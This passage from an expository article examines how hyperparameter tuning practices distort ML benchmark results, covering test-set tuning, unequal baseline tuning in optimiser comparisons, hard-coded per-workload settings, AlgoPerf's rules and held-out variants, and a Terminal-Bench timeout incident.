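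Both sides have a point, but the choice of formula mattered less than the number of trials. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials from the same search data. With either formula, the two samples led to opposite conclusions about whether one classifier ever overtakes the other. Lourie and his co-authors therefore put confidence bands around the curve, which contain the whole true curve with a stated probability. They also prefer the median best score to the mean, because the bands for the mean are useless when the score has no upper or lower limit.

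The 2025 work by the same three researchers partly separates luck from real improvement. It treats each score from a random search as the configuration's average score plus noise from the seed, and estimates the two separately. The researchers tested this with 1,024 training runs in each of three settings, and the method fitted the top-scoring 34% to 57% of runs very well. It can't remove all the luck because it relies on a single validation set. A configuration that happens to suit that set will average a high score on it, however many seeds are used.

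All these methods start from the individual trial scores. If a submitter publishes every score, rather than only a curve or the single best score, readers can apply whichever method they trust, including any developed later.

### How much tuning on the test set inflates a score

Fregonara and colleagues measured what happens when researchers skip the fresh test set. They ran eight models on each of five datasets, giving 40 model-dataset pairs. Two of the datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D (a simplified handwritten-digit task), contain images. The other three are language tasks from GLUE: judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

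For each pair, the researchers did 30 runs. In each run they made a new random split of the data, drew 30 random configurations, trained a model with each, and scored every model on both the validation set and the test set. They then picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compared the two on the test set. Because both came from the same 30 models, any difference was due to the selection rule. The whole experiment involved training 36,000 models and took about 8,000 GPU hours.

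Tuning on the test set raised the average score for all 40 pairs:

| Dataset | Test items per run | Average gain across the eight models, in points | Models that overtook another when only they tuned on the test set | Models that changed rank when all did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | about 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
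| MRPC | about 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The size of the test set explains much of the difference between datasets. A single RTE score has a standard error of about 2 points from the sampling of test items, compared with about 0.2 for CIFAR-10. The gains from choosing the best run differ by a similar factor.

The gains are still well below the roughly two standard errors that the earlier arithmetic would predict for 30 equally good configurations. One reason is that the configurations were not equally good, so only a few could have scored highest. On CIFAR-10, test-set tuning gained nothing in 48% of the runs, nearly always because both rules picked the same configuration. Another reason is that models trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes.

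Tuning on test data also raises scores far less than training on it does. When the researchers trained models on the test items, the best ones reached between 98.9% and 100% accuracy. Choosing among 30 configurations by test score closed less than a tenth of the gap between the accuracy from tuning without test data and the accuracy from training on it.

The researchers repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10.1, an independent set of 2,000 photographs collected in the same way as CIFAR-10. On this set, the configurations chosen on validation data averaged 86.16%, and those chosen on test data averaged 86.12%. The advantage of choosing on test data had disappeared, as expected if it came from luck.

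### Small inflation and changed rankings

In 35 of the 40 pairs, the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the inflation is no worse than the variation researchers already accept. This is true of a single run, but it slightly understates the problem. Ordinary noise lowers a score as often as it raises it, and averaging 30 runs shrinks that noise by a factor of about 5.5. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of test-set tuning, which can only raise a score or leave it unchanged. The measured noise also includes variation from splitting the data anew for each run, whereas all entrants on a public leaderboard are scored on the same test items.

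Even a small gain can matter when entries are close. Dodge and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best models on GLUE could differ by about a tenth of a percentage point. A team that gained one point by tuning on the test set would have passed several honest rivals.

Tuning on the test set changed the rankings mainly when only one model was tuned that way. The researchers tuned one model at a time on the test set and its rivals on validation data. In 18 of 40 cases, the model tuned on the test set overtook at least one rival that had ranked above it. When they tuned all eight models on the test set, only 2 of the 40 changed rank. Both changes were swaps between neighbours whose scores differed by 0.30 points or less, well within the noise, and the top model stayed the same on every dataset. All the models' scores had risen by a similar amount. The CIFAR-10 results add little to this finding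 because the models' scores were too far apart for either kind of tuning to reorder them much.

The harm to a ranking comes mostly from mixing entries tuned on the test set with entries that were not, and a leaderboard that lists only scores doesn't show which are which. If submitters declare which data they used to choose their settings, readers can compare each entry with others tuned in the same way. This also supports the decision of MLE-bench's maintainers to list agents with known test-set feedback separately. If every team on a leaderboard tunes on the test set and says so, the ranking may still be sound, but the scores remain too high as estimates of performance on new data.

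These conclusions hold for a fairly mild form of test-set tuning. All the searches were random, so no test score influenced which configuration came next. The researchers warn that methods which learn from earlier scores, including manual tuning, could inflate results more. Each search had only 30 trials. A repeat with 100 trials and a larger test set also found a small gain, but it covered only one small model. Thirty runs per model is the minimum for this kind of comparison and leaves wide margins of error for individual models. The experiment included no regression tasks, in which a model predicts a quantity, and earlier work suggests that overfitting may be worse there. A team that deliberately exploits a test set can also raise its score much more than a random search would. Other researchers showed this by deliberately overfitting a drug-discovery model, which reached the top ranks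 of its leaderboards.

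## How unequal tuning changes which method appears better

Researchers who introduce a method normally compare it with a baseline, and they usually run both themselves. In the leaf example, Team B's 80% beat an older classifier's 78%. Suppose nobody had tuned the older classifier for these photographs, and it would have reached 80.5% after 200 trials of its own. Team B's method would then have lost by half a point if both had been tuned, even though both published scores could be accurate.

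The argument that unequal tuning makes comparisons unfair has two premises: methods gain different amounts from tuning, and authors control how much they tune their baselines. A reported performance gap therefore combines the new method's merit with the effect of any difference in tuning. Readers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the right amount differs from method to method.

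The second premise can hold even when everyone is honest. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl and colleagues describe how easily researchers can handicap a baseline by accident, for example by picking a learning rate schedule that suits the new method without checking whether it suits the old one. They add that the least careful experiments take the least effort and tend to produce the most impressive results. *OLion* (2026) presents a new optimiser and runs each rival at the default settings recommended in earlier work "to ensure a fair comparison". This treats the rivals alike, but the comparison is fair to them only if the new optimiser's settings were also chosen without tuning on the same tasks.

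### How much different methods gain

Dahl and colleagues' finding that an optimiser's best shared configuration still lost 17% to 24% on its worst workload supports the first premise. They calculated this loss as

Φ(H) = min over h of [ max over w of |val(w, h) − best(w)| / best(w) ]

Here H is the set of 100 configurations tested for an optimiser, h is one of them, and w is one of the eight workloads. val(w, h) is the validation result of h on w, and best(w) is the best result any of the 100 achieved on w. The fraction is the relative loss from using h instead of the workload's own best configuration. The maximum is h's largest relative loss on any workload, and the minimum is the smallest such maximum among the 100 configurations. A value of zero would mean that one configuration was the best on all eight workloads.

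| Optimiser | Φ | Workload with the largest loss | Error with its own best configuration | Error with the shared configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NadamW | 0.169 | Image recognition (ViT) | 22.5% | 26.3% |
| AdamW | 0.195 | Speech recognition (Conformer) | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Nesterov | 0.230 | Image recognition (ResNet-50) | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Heavy Ball | 0.239 | Image recognition (ResNet-50) | 22.5% | 27.9% |

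NadamW's value of 0.169 means that each of its 100 configurations was at least 16.9% worse than the best one on some workload. For the shared configuration, this relative difference amounts to 3.8 percentage points of error. The same configuration lost only 1.9% on a task that involved predicting molecular properties.

The values are not accurate to three decimal places, because the researchers ran each configuration only once. AdamW's value depends on the Conformer workload, where results vary widely between seeds. One good configuration's error there ranged from 7.6% to 10.4% over 20 runs, so the difference between AdamW and NadamW could be due to chance. Results vary much less on the two image-recognition workloads, so the losses of 17% to 24% on them are mostly real.

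These results show that all four optimisers benefit from tuning for each workload, but they are only weak evidence that some benefit much more than others. A later version of the same benchmark, AlgoPerf, provides better evidence. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, ran 100 configurations of four optimisers on nine workloads. They scored each run by dividing the workload's time limit by the time the run took to reach the target, so a score of 2 means the run took half the limit. For runs that did not reach the target, they extrapolated the time.

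| Optimiser | Average score with one shared configuration | Average score with the best configuration for each workload | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NadamW | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% |
| DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% |

Muon is the fastest of the four after tuning for each workload, and NadamW is the fastest when each uses one configuration for all workloads. An author who tuned Muon for each workload but ran NadamW with one configuration would report that Muon scored twice as high. Muon's score is about 31% higher when both are tuned for each workload and about 6% lower when both use one configuration.

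With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo has the best expected score, because only 1% of its configurations did very badly, compared with 70% or more for the other three optimisers. These failure rates depend partly on the search spaces the researchers chose. The optimisers also had between three and seven hyperparameters to tune, and a small budget covers a search space much more thinly when there are seven.

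The idea that the ranking depends on the tuning budget was already familiar. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Prabhu Teja S, Florian Mai and colleagues, 2020) illustrated it with two imaginary optimisers, each with a single hyperparameter. The first gives excellent results in a very narrow range of values and poor ones elsewhere, while the second gives good results almost everywhere. Someone with a large budget will find the narrow range and prefer the first optimiser, but someone with three trials will probably do better with the second.

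They then compared real optimisers on nine tasks by simulating random searches of many sizes. Tuning additional hyperparameters became more worthwhile as the budget grew, but the most reliable choice, even at large budgets, was Adam with only its learning rate tuned. They treated the search space as part of the method three years before Dahl and colleagues did, defining an optimiser as an update rule together with a probability distribution from which users draw its hyperparameters.

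### One optimiser with two search spaces

Two methods can have the same number of trials and still be tuned unequally if their search spaces differ, as the narrow and broad spaces for AdamW described earlier do. Besides the learning rate, these spaces differ in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Weight decay ranges from 0.02 to 0.5 in the narrow space and from 0.000005 to 2 in the broad one. A momentum setting is also fixed in the narrow space but tuned in the broad one.

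For each simulated search, Dahl and colleagues drew results at random from the 100 real ones for that space, with repeats allowed, and kept the best. The table gives the median of 1,000 such searches, with budgets of 20 trials and of five:

| Workload | Better scores are | Narrow, 20 trials | Broad, 20 trials | Narrow, 5 trials | Broad, 5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo (advert clicks) | Lower | 0.12401 | 0.12409 | 0.12404 | 0.12432 |
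| FastMRI (medical scans) | Higher | 0.7347 | 0.7343 | 0.7345 | 0.7338 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | Lower | 23.3% | 24.3% | 23.4% | 26.8% |
| ViT (images) | Lower | 22.0% | 23.6% | 22.3% | 24.7% |
| Conformer (speech) | Lower | 7.6% | 8.1% | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| DeepSpeech (speech) | Lower | 11.3% | 12.1% | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| OGBG (molecules) | Higher | 0.282 | 0.276 | 0.279 | 0.269 |
| WMT (translation) | Higher | 31.35 | 31.00 | 31.18 | 30.50 |

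Dahl and colleagues' claim that the narrow space's results are "markedly better" on all the workloads is too strong for Criteo and FastMRI. The differences there at 20 trials are about 0.06% of the score, less than the spread between seeds of a single configuration. The published table also contains two medians that lie outside their quartiles. One is the broad space's result on Criteo, so that comparison is best treated as a tie. The other is the narrow space's result on ViT, which should probably be 22.1%, a change too small to matter.

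Five trials in the narrow space also gave a better median than 20 trials in the broad one on all eight workloads, although again only barely on Criteo and FastMRI. Narrowing the search space therefore helped more than quadrupling the number of trials. Knowing where to search usually comes from earlier tuning, by the same team or someone else, and the trial count doesn't include that tuning.

Suppose an author relabelled AdamW with the narrow search space as a new optimiser and compared it with AdamW in the broad space, giving each 20 trials. The relabelled version would win by about a point on ResNet-50 and 1.6 points on ViT. Readers could see the problem from the two search spaces, but not from the final hyperparameter values and trial count.

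The choice of search space can also reverse the order of two optimisers that really are different. Dahl and colleagues gave AdamW and NadamW three kinds of search space each, always with 20 trials per workload. They combined the training times into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the fastest on every workload:

| Search space | AdamW | NadamW |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges, with momentum tuned | 0.600 | 0.850 |
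| Ranges, with momentum fixed at 0.9 | 0.597 | 0.600 |
| A list of 20 configurations that had done well before | 0.725 | 0.836 |

NadamW wins easily if momentum is tuned for both optimisers, and the two tie if it is tuned for neither. If AdamW is tuned over the list and NadamW over the ranges with fixed momentum, AdamW wins by 0.125. All six search spaces look reasonable, so a reader who saw only one pair of scores would have little reason to doubt the comparison.

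### Speedups that shrank after equal tuning

Several advantages claimed for new training methods have disappeared once other researchers tuned the old method properly. Dahl and colleagues describe RAdam, a 2020 modification of Adam that outperformed the original on image and translation tasks. A year later, two other researchers found that ordinary Adam did as well or slightly better when they tuned its warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero. Similarly, the optimisers LARS and LAMB were presented by their inventors as necessary for training with very large batches, but other researchers later got similar speeds from well-tuned standard methods.

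The largest recent example concerns pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for this stage, and the inventors of alternatives have typically claimed that theirs are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with the same procedure, then compared them.

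They started each optimiser from settings similar to those in its original paper. They then varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss (the model's prediction error) by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of training text. For larger models, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed between combinations. For the largest, with 1.2 billion weights, they predicted the best values from a fitted formula.

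The speedup is the amount of text AdamW would need to match a rival's final loss, divided by the amount the rival used. Small tuning errors change this ratio a lot because loss falls very slowly with more training. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, give the arithmetic. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a 2% change in loss changes the estimated compute by about 2% / 0.05 = 40%. A baseline whose loss is 2% too high can therefore make a rival look about 40% faster.

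The baselines in earlier papers were often further off than that. Many of the papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in this recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million weights, which is as much as most of the new optimisers had claimed. After equal tuning, little of the claimed advantage remained:

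| Optimiser | Claimed speedup over AdamW | Speedup after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | None of significance for models below 0.5 billion weights |
| MARS, Cautious AdamW | 2× | Below 1.2× on average |
| Muon | 2× | About 1.3× up to 0.5 billion weights, about 1.1× at 1.2 billion |
| Soap | 1.4× | About 1.3× up to 0.5 billion weights, about 1.1× at 1.2 billion |

Soap's inventors made the most accurate claim, and they were among the few who ran a separate hyperparameter search for AdamW. Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate correctly for their setup, but the setup was unusual because their software did not fully shuffle the training text. This made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would normally be.

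Giving every optimiser identical settings would not have solved the problem, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and about 0.1 for AdamW. Any shared value would put at least one of them at a disadvantage. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers for language models, also says that AdamW can perform worse with default settings, and that a new method can do worse with settings chosen for AdamW. It lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, from the learning rate to numerical precision.

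### Whether the remaining gains are real

Wen and colleagues make a convincing case that weak baselines account for much of the claimed speedup. Their finding that the remaining speedup shrinks as models grow is less secure. They used a formula to predict settings for the largest models, and checked it with a full search at 1.2 billion weights only for AdamW. If the formula predicted slightly worse settings for Muon, the measured speedup for Muon would be too low.

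Qiu and colleagues suspect something of this kind. They derived rules for how the learning rate and weight decay of several optimisers should change as a model gets wider and deeper. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a third optimiser, Shampoo, stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When the settings were scaled incorrectly, the advantage quickly vanished. If they are right, unequal tuning had hidden a real gain at the larger sizes. But the two studies used different data and setups, so comparing them doesn't settle which estimate is right.

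Later results also differ by setting. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again puts Muon with ordinary weight decay about 10% ahead of AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, in a setup adopted from the first study. MuonH, a new variant that controls the size of the weights differently, was 20% to 30% ahead. MuonH also reached a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion weights, but both of those runs used hand-picked settings, so the largest comparison had the weakest control over tuning.

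*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares optimizers on four tasks for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. On two tasks, no alternative beat AdamW after equally careful tuning. On a third, three alternatives beat it by tiny margins. On the fourth, a language task, Muon and a version of MARS had a clear lead. The study used one model size and one batch size per task.

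Equal tuning makes a comparison fair only for the conditions under which the tuning was done, so researchers who tune carefully can still disagree about which method is better. Wen and colleagues discuss a benchmark from about the same time, by Semenov and others, in which AdEMAMix and MARS outperformed Muon. They attribute most of the difference between the two studies' results to batch size. Semenov's group processed at most 0.1 million tokens (word fragments) per update in its most thoroughly tuned experiments, while Wen's group processed at least 0.4 million.

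### Fixing the tuning budget in the rules

Competition organisers can write the tuning procedure into the rules instead of leaving authors to tune their rivals' methods. AlgoPerf does this with two rulesets.

The external tuning ruleset mentioned earlier gave every submission 20 trials per workload in 2023 and repeated the search five times. Submitters must declare either one search space for all workloads or a fixed list of 20 configurations. In each search, the organisers select the configuration that reaches the validation target fastest and record its time to reach the test target. The result is the median of the five times. The time spent on the other 19 trials doesn't count, as if the user had 20 machines running in parallel.

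Under the self-tuning ruleset, submitters get no outside tuning. They can use one configuration everywhere or write a program that adjusts its own hyperparameters, but time spent trying values counts as training time. Tuning therefore helps only if it saves more time than it takes. To compensate, the rules allow runs to last up to three times the external ruleset's limit in the 2023 version and 1.5 times in the 2026 version.

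This weakens the second premise of the unfair-comparison argument, because nobody has to tune a rival's method. Each team has a reason to make its own entry as strong as possible, and one team's entry serves as another's baseline. The rules also forbid code that recognises a particular workload and loads special settings for it.

The rules limit tuning on each workload during scoring, but they don't limit total tuning. Dahl and colleagues explicitly allow a submitter to find a single configuration through a compute-intensive search beforehand, reasoning that it still has to work on every workload. The list option is more open to abuse. They built their own lists by cycling through the eight workloads and adding a configuration that had done well on each, so a list of 20 could include at least two per workload. They concede that 20 trials for so few workloads may allow too much specialised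 tuning. Their workload variants reduce this risk, since an entry that fails on a variant loses credit for the original.

Declared settings still matter a lot under the self-tuning ruleset. In the 2026 round, an entry submitted as AdEMAMix came second of 13 with a score of 0.519. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower form of momentum to AdamW, and this entry phased it in over 500,000 steps. But the workloads run for only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the slow momentum hardly took effect, and Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues describe the entry as essentially well-tuned AdamW. Another AdEMAMix entry, which did use the slow momentum, came twelfth with 0.246. Without the declared value of 500,000, readers would have credited the new method with a result that essentially belonged to the AdamW baseline.

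The same round included two entries for the Muon optimiser, which scored 0.285 and 0.423. The researchers removed the differences between them one at a time. Switching the software framework added 0.012 and a more efficient implementation added 0.017. Using the better entry's hyperparameters added 0.109, so tuning accounted for nearly four-fifths of the gap.

### Methods that claim to need no tuning

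A self-tuning competition is also a natural test for optimisers promoted as not needing users to choose a learning rate. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, tested several of these optimisers on eight AlgoPerf workloads. They estimate a suitable learning rate during training, for example from how far the weights have moved from their starting point.

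The learning-rate-free methods performed poorly compared with AdamW and NadamW when run with the default settings from their original papers. AdamW and NadamW also used one configuration throughout, but their defaults were based on evidence from many workloads. The researchers then searched for settings of the learning-rate-free methods that worked well across all the workloads. The best methods improved a great deal and became competitive, but still finished slightly behind a similarly calibrated NadamW.

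Here unequal tuning favoured the established method. Comparing the methods only at their published defaults would have made the new ones look much worse than they were. Equal calibration changed the size of the gap but not its direction. The researchers calibrated and tested on the same workloads, so the improved settings might do less well on other workloads.

Most of these methods weren't free of tuning either. Four still came with a recommendation to use a predetermined learning-rate schedule, and good results depended on a suitable training length, which varied between workloads. A full declaration would show these choices even if a method's name suggests there are none.

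### Limiting tuning compared with declaring it

A fixed budget makes entries directly comparable, but only at that budget. Muon's 2026 results suggest that a ranking based on one configuration can undervalue a method for users who can run a hundred trials. A limit of 20 trials can overvalue a method for someone who can run a large model only once. AlgoPerf's external ruleset also relies on random sampling, so a method that works especially well with a cleverer search gets no credit for it. The organisers or submitters also have to pay for all the scoring runs.

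Declaring how each method was tuned takes far less compute than repeating the searches, and it works for almost any leaderboard. If submitters publish the score of every trial, readers can estimate the result for their own tuning budget. But a declaration can't fix a weak baseline. A reader who learns that the AdamW baseline used default settings knows that the reported speedup is unreliable, but can't tell whether the true speedup is 1.4 times, 1.1 times or nothing. Wen and colleagues had to rerun the searches to find out.

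Limits are therefore the better choice for a benchmark meant to decide which general-purpose method is best, and declaration is more practical for a leaderboard that collects results on a single dataset. The two also work well together. Under AlgoPerf's external ruleset, the organisers draw the scored trials from the submitter's declared search space. A team that tuned in a narrow range but declared a much broader one would probably lower its own score, so it has a reason to declare its search space accurately.

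## Hard-coded values that a declaration leaves out

When organisers draw trials from a declared search space, they check only the hyperparameters in that space. A value the submitter wrote into the code stays the same in every trial. In the leaf example, the number of passes through the training set is fixed at 40 in this way. After its 200 trials, Team B could also have written its learning rate, depth and dropout rate into the script and submitted an empty search space.

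Whether that would be dishonest depends on what the organisers ask. OGB asks which hyperparameters a submitter tuned, so an empty answer would be false. AlgoPerf's self-tuning ruleset requires only that users have nothing left to tune, which Team B's script would meet. Either way, a reader could mistake a heavily tuned program for a method that needs no tuning.

### Kinds of hard-coded value

The simplest hard-coded value is a constant that the program uses for every task. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that the best self-tuning entry in the first AlgoPerf competition, a version of the optimiser Schedule Free AdamW, used a single configuration for all workloads. They call the entry hyperparameter-free. Its users have nothing to set, but the entry's developers still had to choose the values.

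A submitter can also write in a different constant for each dataset. If the leaf benchmark had sister datasets of flowers and fungi, the code might contain this branch:

```
if dataset == "leaves":
    learning_rate = 0.001
else if dataset == "flowers":
    learning_rate = 0.0003
else if dataset == "fungi":
    learning_rate = 0.003
```

The three values could also be in launch scripts, the short files that start each run. The training code then looks general because it takes the learning rate as an input, and a reader has to open all three scripts to see that the rates differ. Separate values are fine on a leaderboard that ranks each dataset on its own, as long as the submitter declares them. They are misleading if the submitter claims the method works everywhere with the same settings.

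A lookup does the same job without using the dataset's name. The program works out which task it is running and loads settings that the submitter stored in advance:

```
fingerprint = shapes of all weight arrays in the model
if fingerprint in stored_settings:
    settings = stored_settings[fingerprint]
else:
    settings = default_settings
```

Parameter shapes are the dimensions of the arrays that hold a network's weights. They usually differ between architectures, so they can identify a workload even if the organisers hide its name.

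Some values don't appear in the submission because a software library supplies them. The AlgoPerf organisers built every workload in two frameworks, JAX and PyTorch, and had to match their defaults by hand. By default, the frameworks draw the starting weights of a standard layer from different distributions, use different small constants in layer normalisation, and compute the common GELU function in different ways. Switching frameworks can therefore change all three even if the submitter doesn't enter any new values.

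Scoring code has defaults too. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) audited a benchmark for identifying molecules from their mass spectra. The average distance between one model's predictions and the true molecules was 12.6 when the scoring software's threshold was set to 15 and 38.0 when it was set to 100, although the predictions were identical. Limits on a run, such as the maximum time per task, can also affect a score.

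Of the hard-coded values, a fixed seed is the hardest to judge by reading the code, because the line "seed = 17" looks the same whether the submitter picked the number arbitrarily or tried 500 seeds and kept the best.

### AlgoPerf's rule

AlgoPerf's rules let a submitter hard-code one configuration after a compute-intensive search, because that configuration still has to work on every workload. They forbid code that recognises a workload and loads special settings for it. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl and colleagues give the shapes of the weights as an example of how code might recognise a workload, and they extend the ban to stored weights from earlier training.

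The rule allows a submission to use the shapes for other purposes, such as switching to a routine that needs less memory or applying different update rules to different types of layer. Dahl and colleagues suggest asking what information the code uses and how. As a rule of thumb, they would accept a submission if it would do something reasonable on an unseen workload without further human engineering.

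Suppose two researchers each submit NadamW and declare no tuned hyperparameters. Each has run the same 100 configurations on all eight workloads, for a total of 800 runs. One hard-codes the single configuration that performed best across the eight workloads. The other hard-codes a configuration for each workload and adds a lookup to select the matching one.

The entry with eight constants will do much better on the benchmark. In the later AlgoPerf experiments on nine workloads, NadamW's average score was about 1.5 times as high with separate configurations as with a shared one. But the eight-constant entry loses its advantage on a new workload, because its lookup has no value to load. A user would have to repeat the search to get similar results. The entry with one constant runs on the new workload as it did on the others, so its benchmark score is a better guide to what the user will get.

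Both researchers did the same amount of tuning, but AlgoPerf's rules don't require them to report the 800 runs. Dahl and colleagues ask for more disclosure only when a submission uses a learned training algorithm, and then the submitter should describe the data behind it. This seems a reasonable compromise for a benchmark of general-purpose methods.

This reasoning does not apply to a leaderboard with one dataset. A single constant there has to work on only one task, so it can be fitted as closely as any entry in a lookup table. Submitters to such a leaderboard should declare the constant and the search used to choose it.

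Hard-coded values are harder to spot in a formula. A submission might calculate its learning rate from the number of weights in the model, which would give a value for any workload. If the formula has two fitted numbers, it probably expresses a real pattern. But a polynomial with eight fitted coefficients can pass exactly through eight stored learning rates, and would then work as a lookup table on the benchmark's own workloads. There would be little reason to expect a sensible learning rate from it on an unseen workload. Comparing the number of fitted values with the number of workloads is a simple way to spot this.

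### Interface, jury and held-out workloads

AlgoPerf enforces its rule partly by restricting what submitters can write. They write four functions, which set the batch size, prepare the optimiser's internal state, select training data and update the weights. Under the external tuning ruleset, they also provide a search space. The organisers supply everything else, including the model, data preparation, timing and evaluation, and submitters must use the organisers' versions of JAX or PyTorch. These restrictions prevent submitters from changing most defaults and run limits.

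The interface still allows a separate batch size for each workload, because optimisers need different amounts of memory and the hardware is fixed. This is a hard-coded value per task, although an openly permitted one. It also creates a possible loophole, because a submitter could give every workload a slightly different batch size and write an update function that identifies the workload by counting the examples in a batch.

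Dahl and colleagues accept that no interface or set of rules can exclude every such trick. They leave individual cases to a "spirit jury", which can disqualify a submission that breaks the intention of the rules. Similarly, in *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, OpenAI acknowledges that there is no perfectly clear line between acceptable and unacceptable offline tuning in Parameter Golf, its contest for very small language models, and reserves the right to disqualify runs that go against the spirit of the contest.

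The other safeguard uses the workload variants mentioned earlier, which change details such as the activation function or the number of layers. After all submissions are final, the organisers randomly pick one of each workload's three variants as a held-out workload. A submission that fails on a held-out workload loses its score on the original workload, but doing well on one doesn't raise its score.

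A memorised setting should often fail when tested on a variant of the network. If the variant has different layers, its shapes won't match the stored fingerprint. Even when the fingerprint matches, the stored settings may not suit the changed network.

The test has gaps, though. To save compute, the organisers of the first competition drew only one variant per dataset, which left two of the eight workloads, ViT (images) and DeepSpeech (speech), without one. Three of the six variants changed only an activation function or the scale of some starting values, so the weights kept the same shapes. Submitters also knew all the possible variants in advance and could have stored settings for them too.

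### The nine voided scores

Nine scores in that competition became void because a submission failed to train the corresponding variant. The times below are fractions of the external ruleset's time limit, and the ratios are approximate because the published times are rounded.

| Submission | Workload with the voided score | Time on the variant | Fastest valid time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | OGBG (molecules) | 0.68 | 0.12 | 5.7 |
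| Cyclic LR | OGBG | 0.51 | 0.12 | 4.3 |
| Generalized Adam | OGBG | 0.64 | 0.12 | 5.3 |
| NadamP | OGBG | 0.74 | 0.12 | 6.2 |
| Schedule Free AdamW | OGBG | 0.61 | 0.12 | 5.1 |
| Schedule Free Prodigy | FastMRI (medical scans) | 0.65 | 0.15 | 4.3 |
| CASPR Adaptive | WMT (translation) | Error | 0.12 | None |
| NadamW Sequential (self-tuning) | Criteo (advert clicks) | 0.57 | 0.07 | 8 |
| NadamW Sequential (self-tuning) | WMT | 1.57 | 0.21 | 7.5 |

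Eight of the nine runs reached the variant's target but failed because they took more than four times as long as the fastest valid entry, which AlgoPerf treats as not finishing. The other run, by CASPR Adaptive, stopped with an error before its first evaluation.

These failures do not show that anyone had hard-coded settings for particular workloads. One of the voided scores belonged to the organisers' own baseline. The five failures on the molecule workload depended on one very fast competing entry, CASPR Adaptive. Without it, the fastest time on that variant would have been 0.19 and the cut-off about 0.76, so all five entries would probably have kept their scores. An optimiser can also fail because it is sensitive to the change in the network.

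The voided scores made little difference to the ranking. When Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the results of the external ruleset without the held-out workloads, only CASPR Adaptive and Amos swapped places. The score of the runner-up, Schedule Free AdamW, rose from 0.708 to 0.774, much closer to the winner's 0.778. The researchers propose replacing the six held-out variants with one or two more ordinary workloads, which would need less computing and engineering. They acknowledge that the variants may have discouraged submitters from overfitting, an effect that the recalculation can't measure. If every workload is public, the interface and the jury will have to do more to exclude stored settings.

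### The Terminal-Bench time limits

Run limits can affect a leaderboard, as changed time limits did at Terminal-Bench in September 2025. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the company OpenBlock Labs had run its agent, OB-1, with a 30-minute limit on every task, while the benchmark's own limit for most tasks was five minutes. The change gave the agent more time on 75 tasks, the same time on two and less on three.

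The organisers removed OB-1's score because extra time can make a task easier. The company quickly resubmitted with the correct limits, and by 10 September OB-1 was back at the top. Its return suggests that it did not need the longer limits to rank first, although they may have raised its first score.

Re-running the original submission unchanged would not have exposed the problem. The 30-minute limit was part of the submitted setup, so OB-1 would have had the same extra time and probably would have scored about the same.

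A score depends on the declared settings, the undeclared ones and chance. Re-running unchanged code repeats both groups of settings, so a matching score shows only that together they produce the result. If the code also fixes the seed, the re-run may repeat the effects of chance too. To find undeclared hard-coded values of any kind, a reviewer has to read the code or change something before running it.

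### How a reviewer finds hidden values

When comparing the code with the declaration, it is better to list every constant in the code, configuration files and launch scripts first, and then mark the ones that the declaration mentions. Looking only for contradictions between the paper and the code would miss most undeclared values, because the paper doesn't mention them. *ReproBridge* describes an AI-assisted comparison of papers with their code that recorded 238 such contradictions, involving 669 reported measurements, but nobody measured how much they affected the scores.

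The new version of MassSpecGym runs a script on each submission to look for known faults, including altered scoring settings, and a maintainer then compares the paper with the submitter's description of the method. But nobody can find a hard-coded value in code that the submitter didn't include. *Position* notes that public code sometimes lacks steps that raised the published score, such as averaging the predictions of several models.

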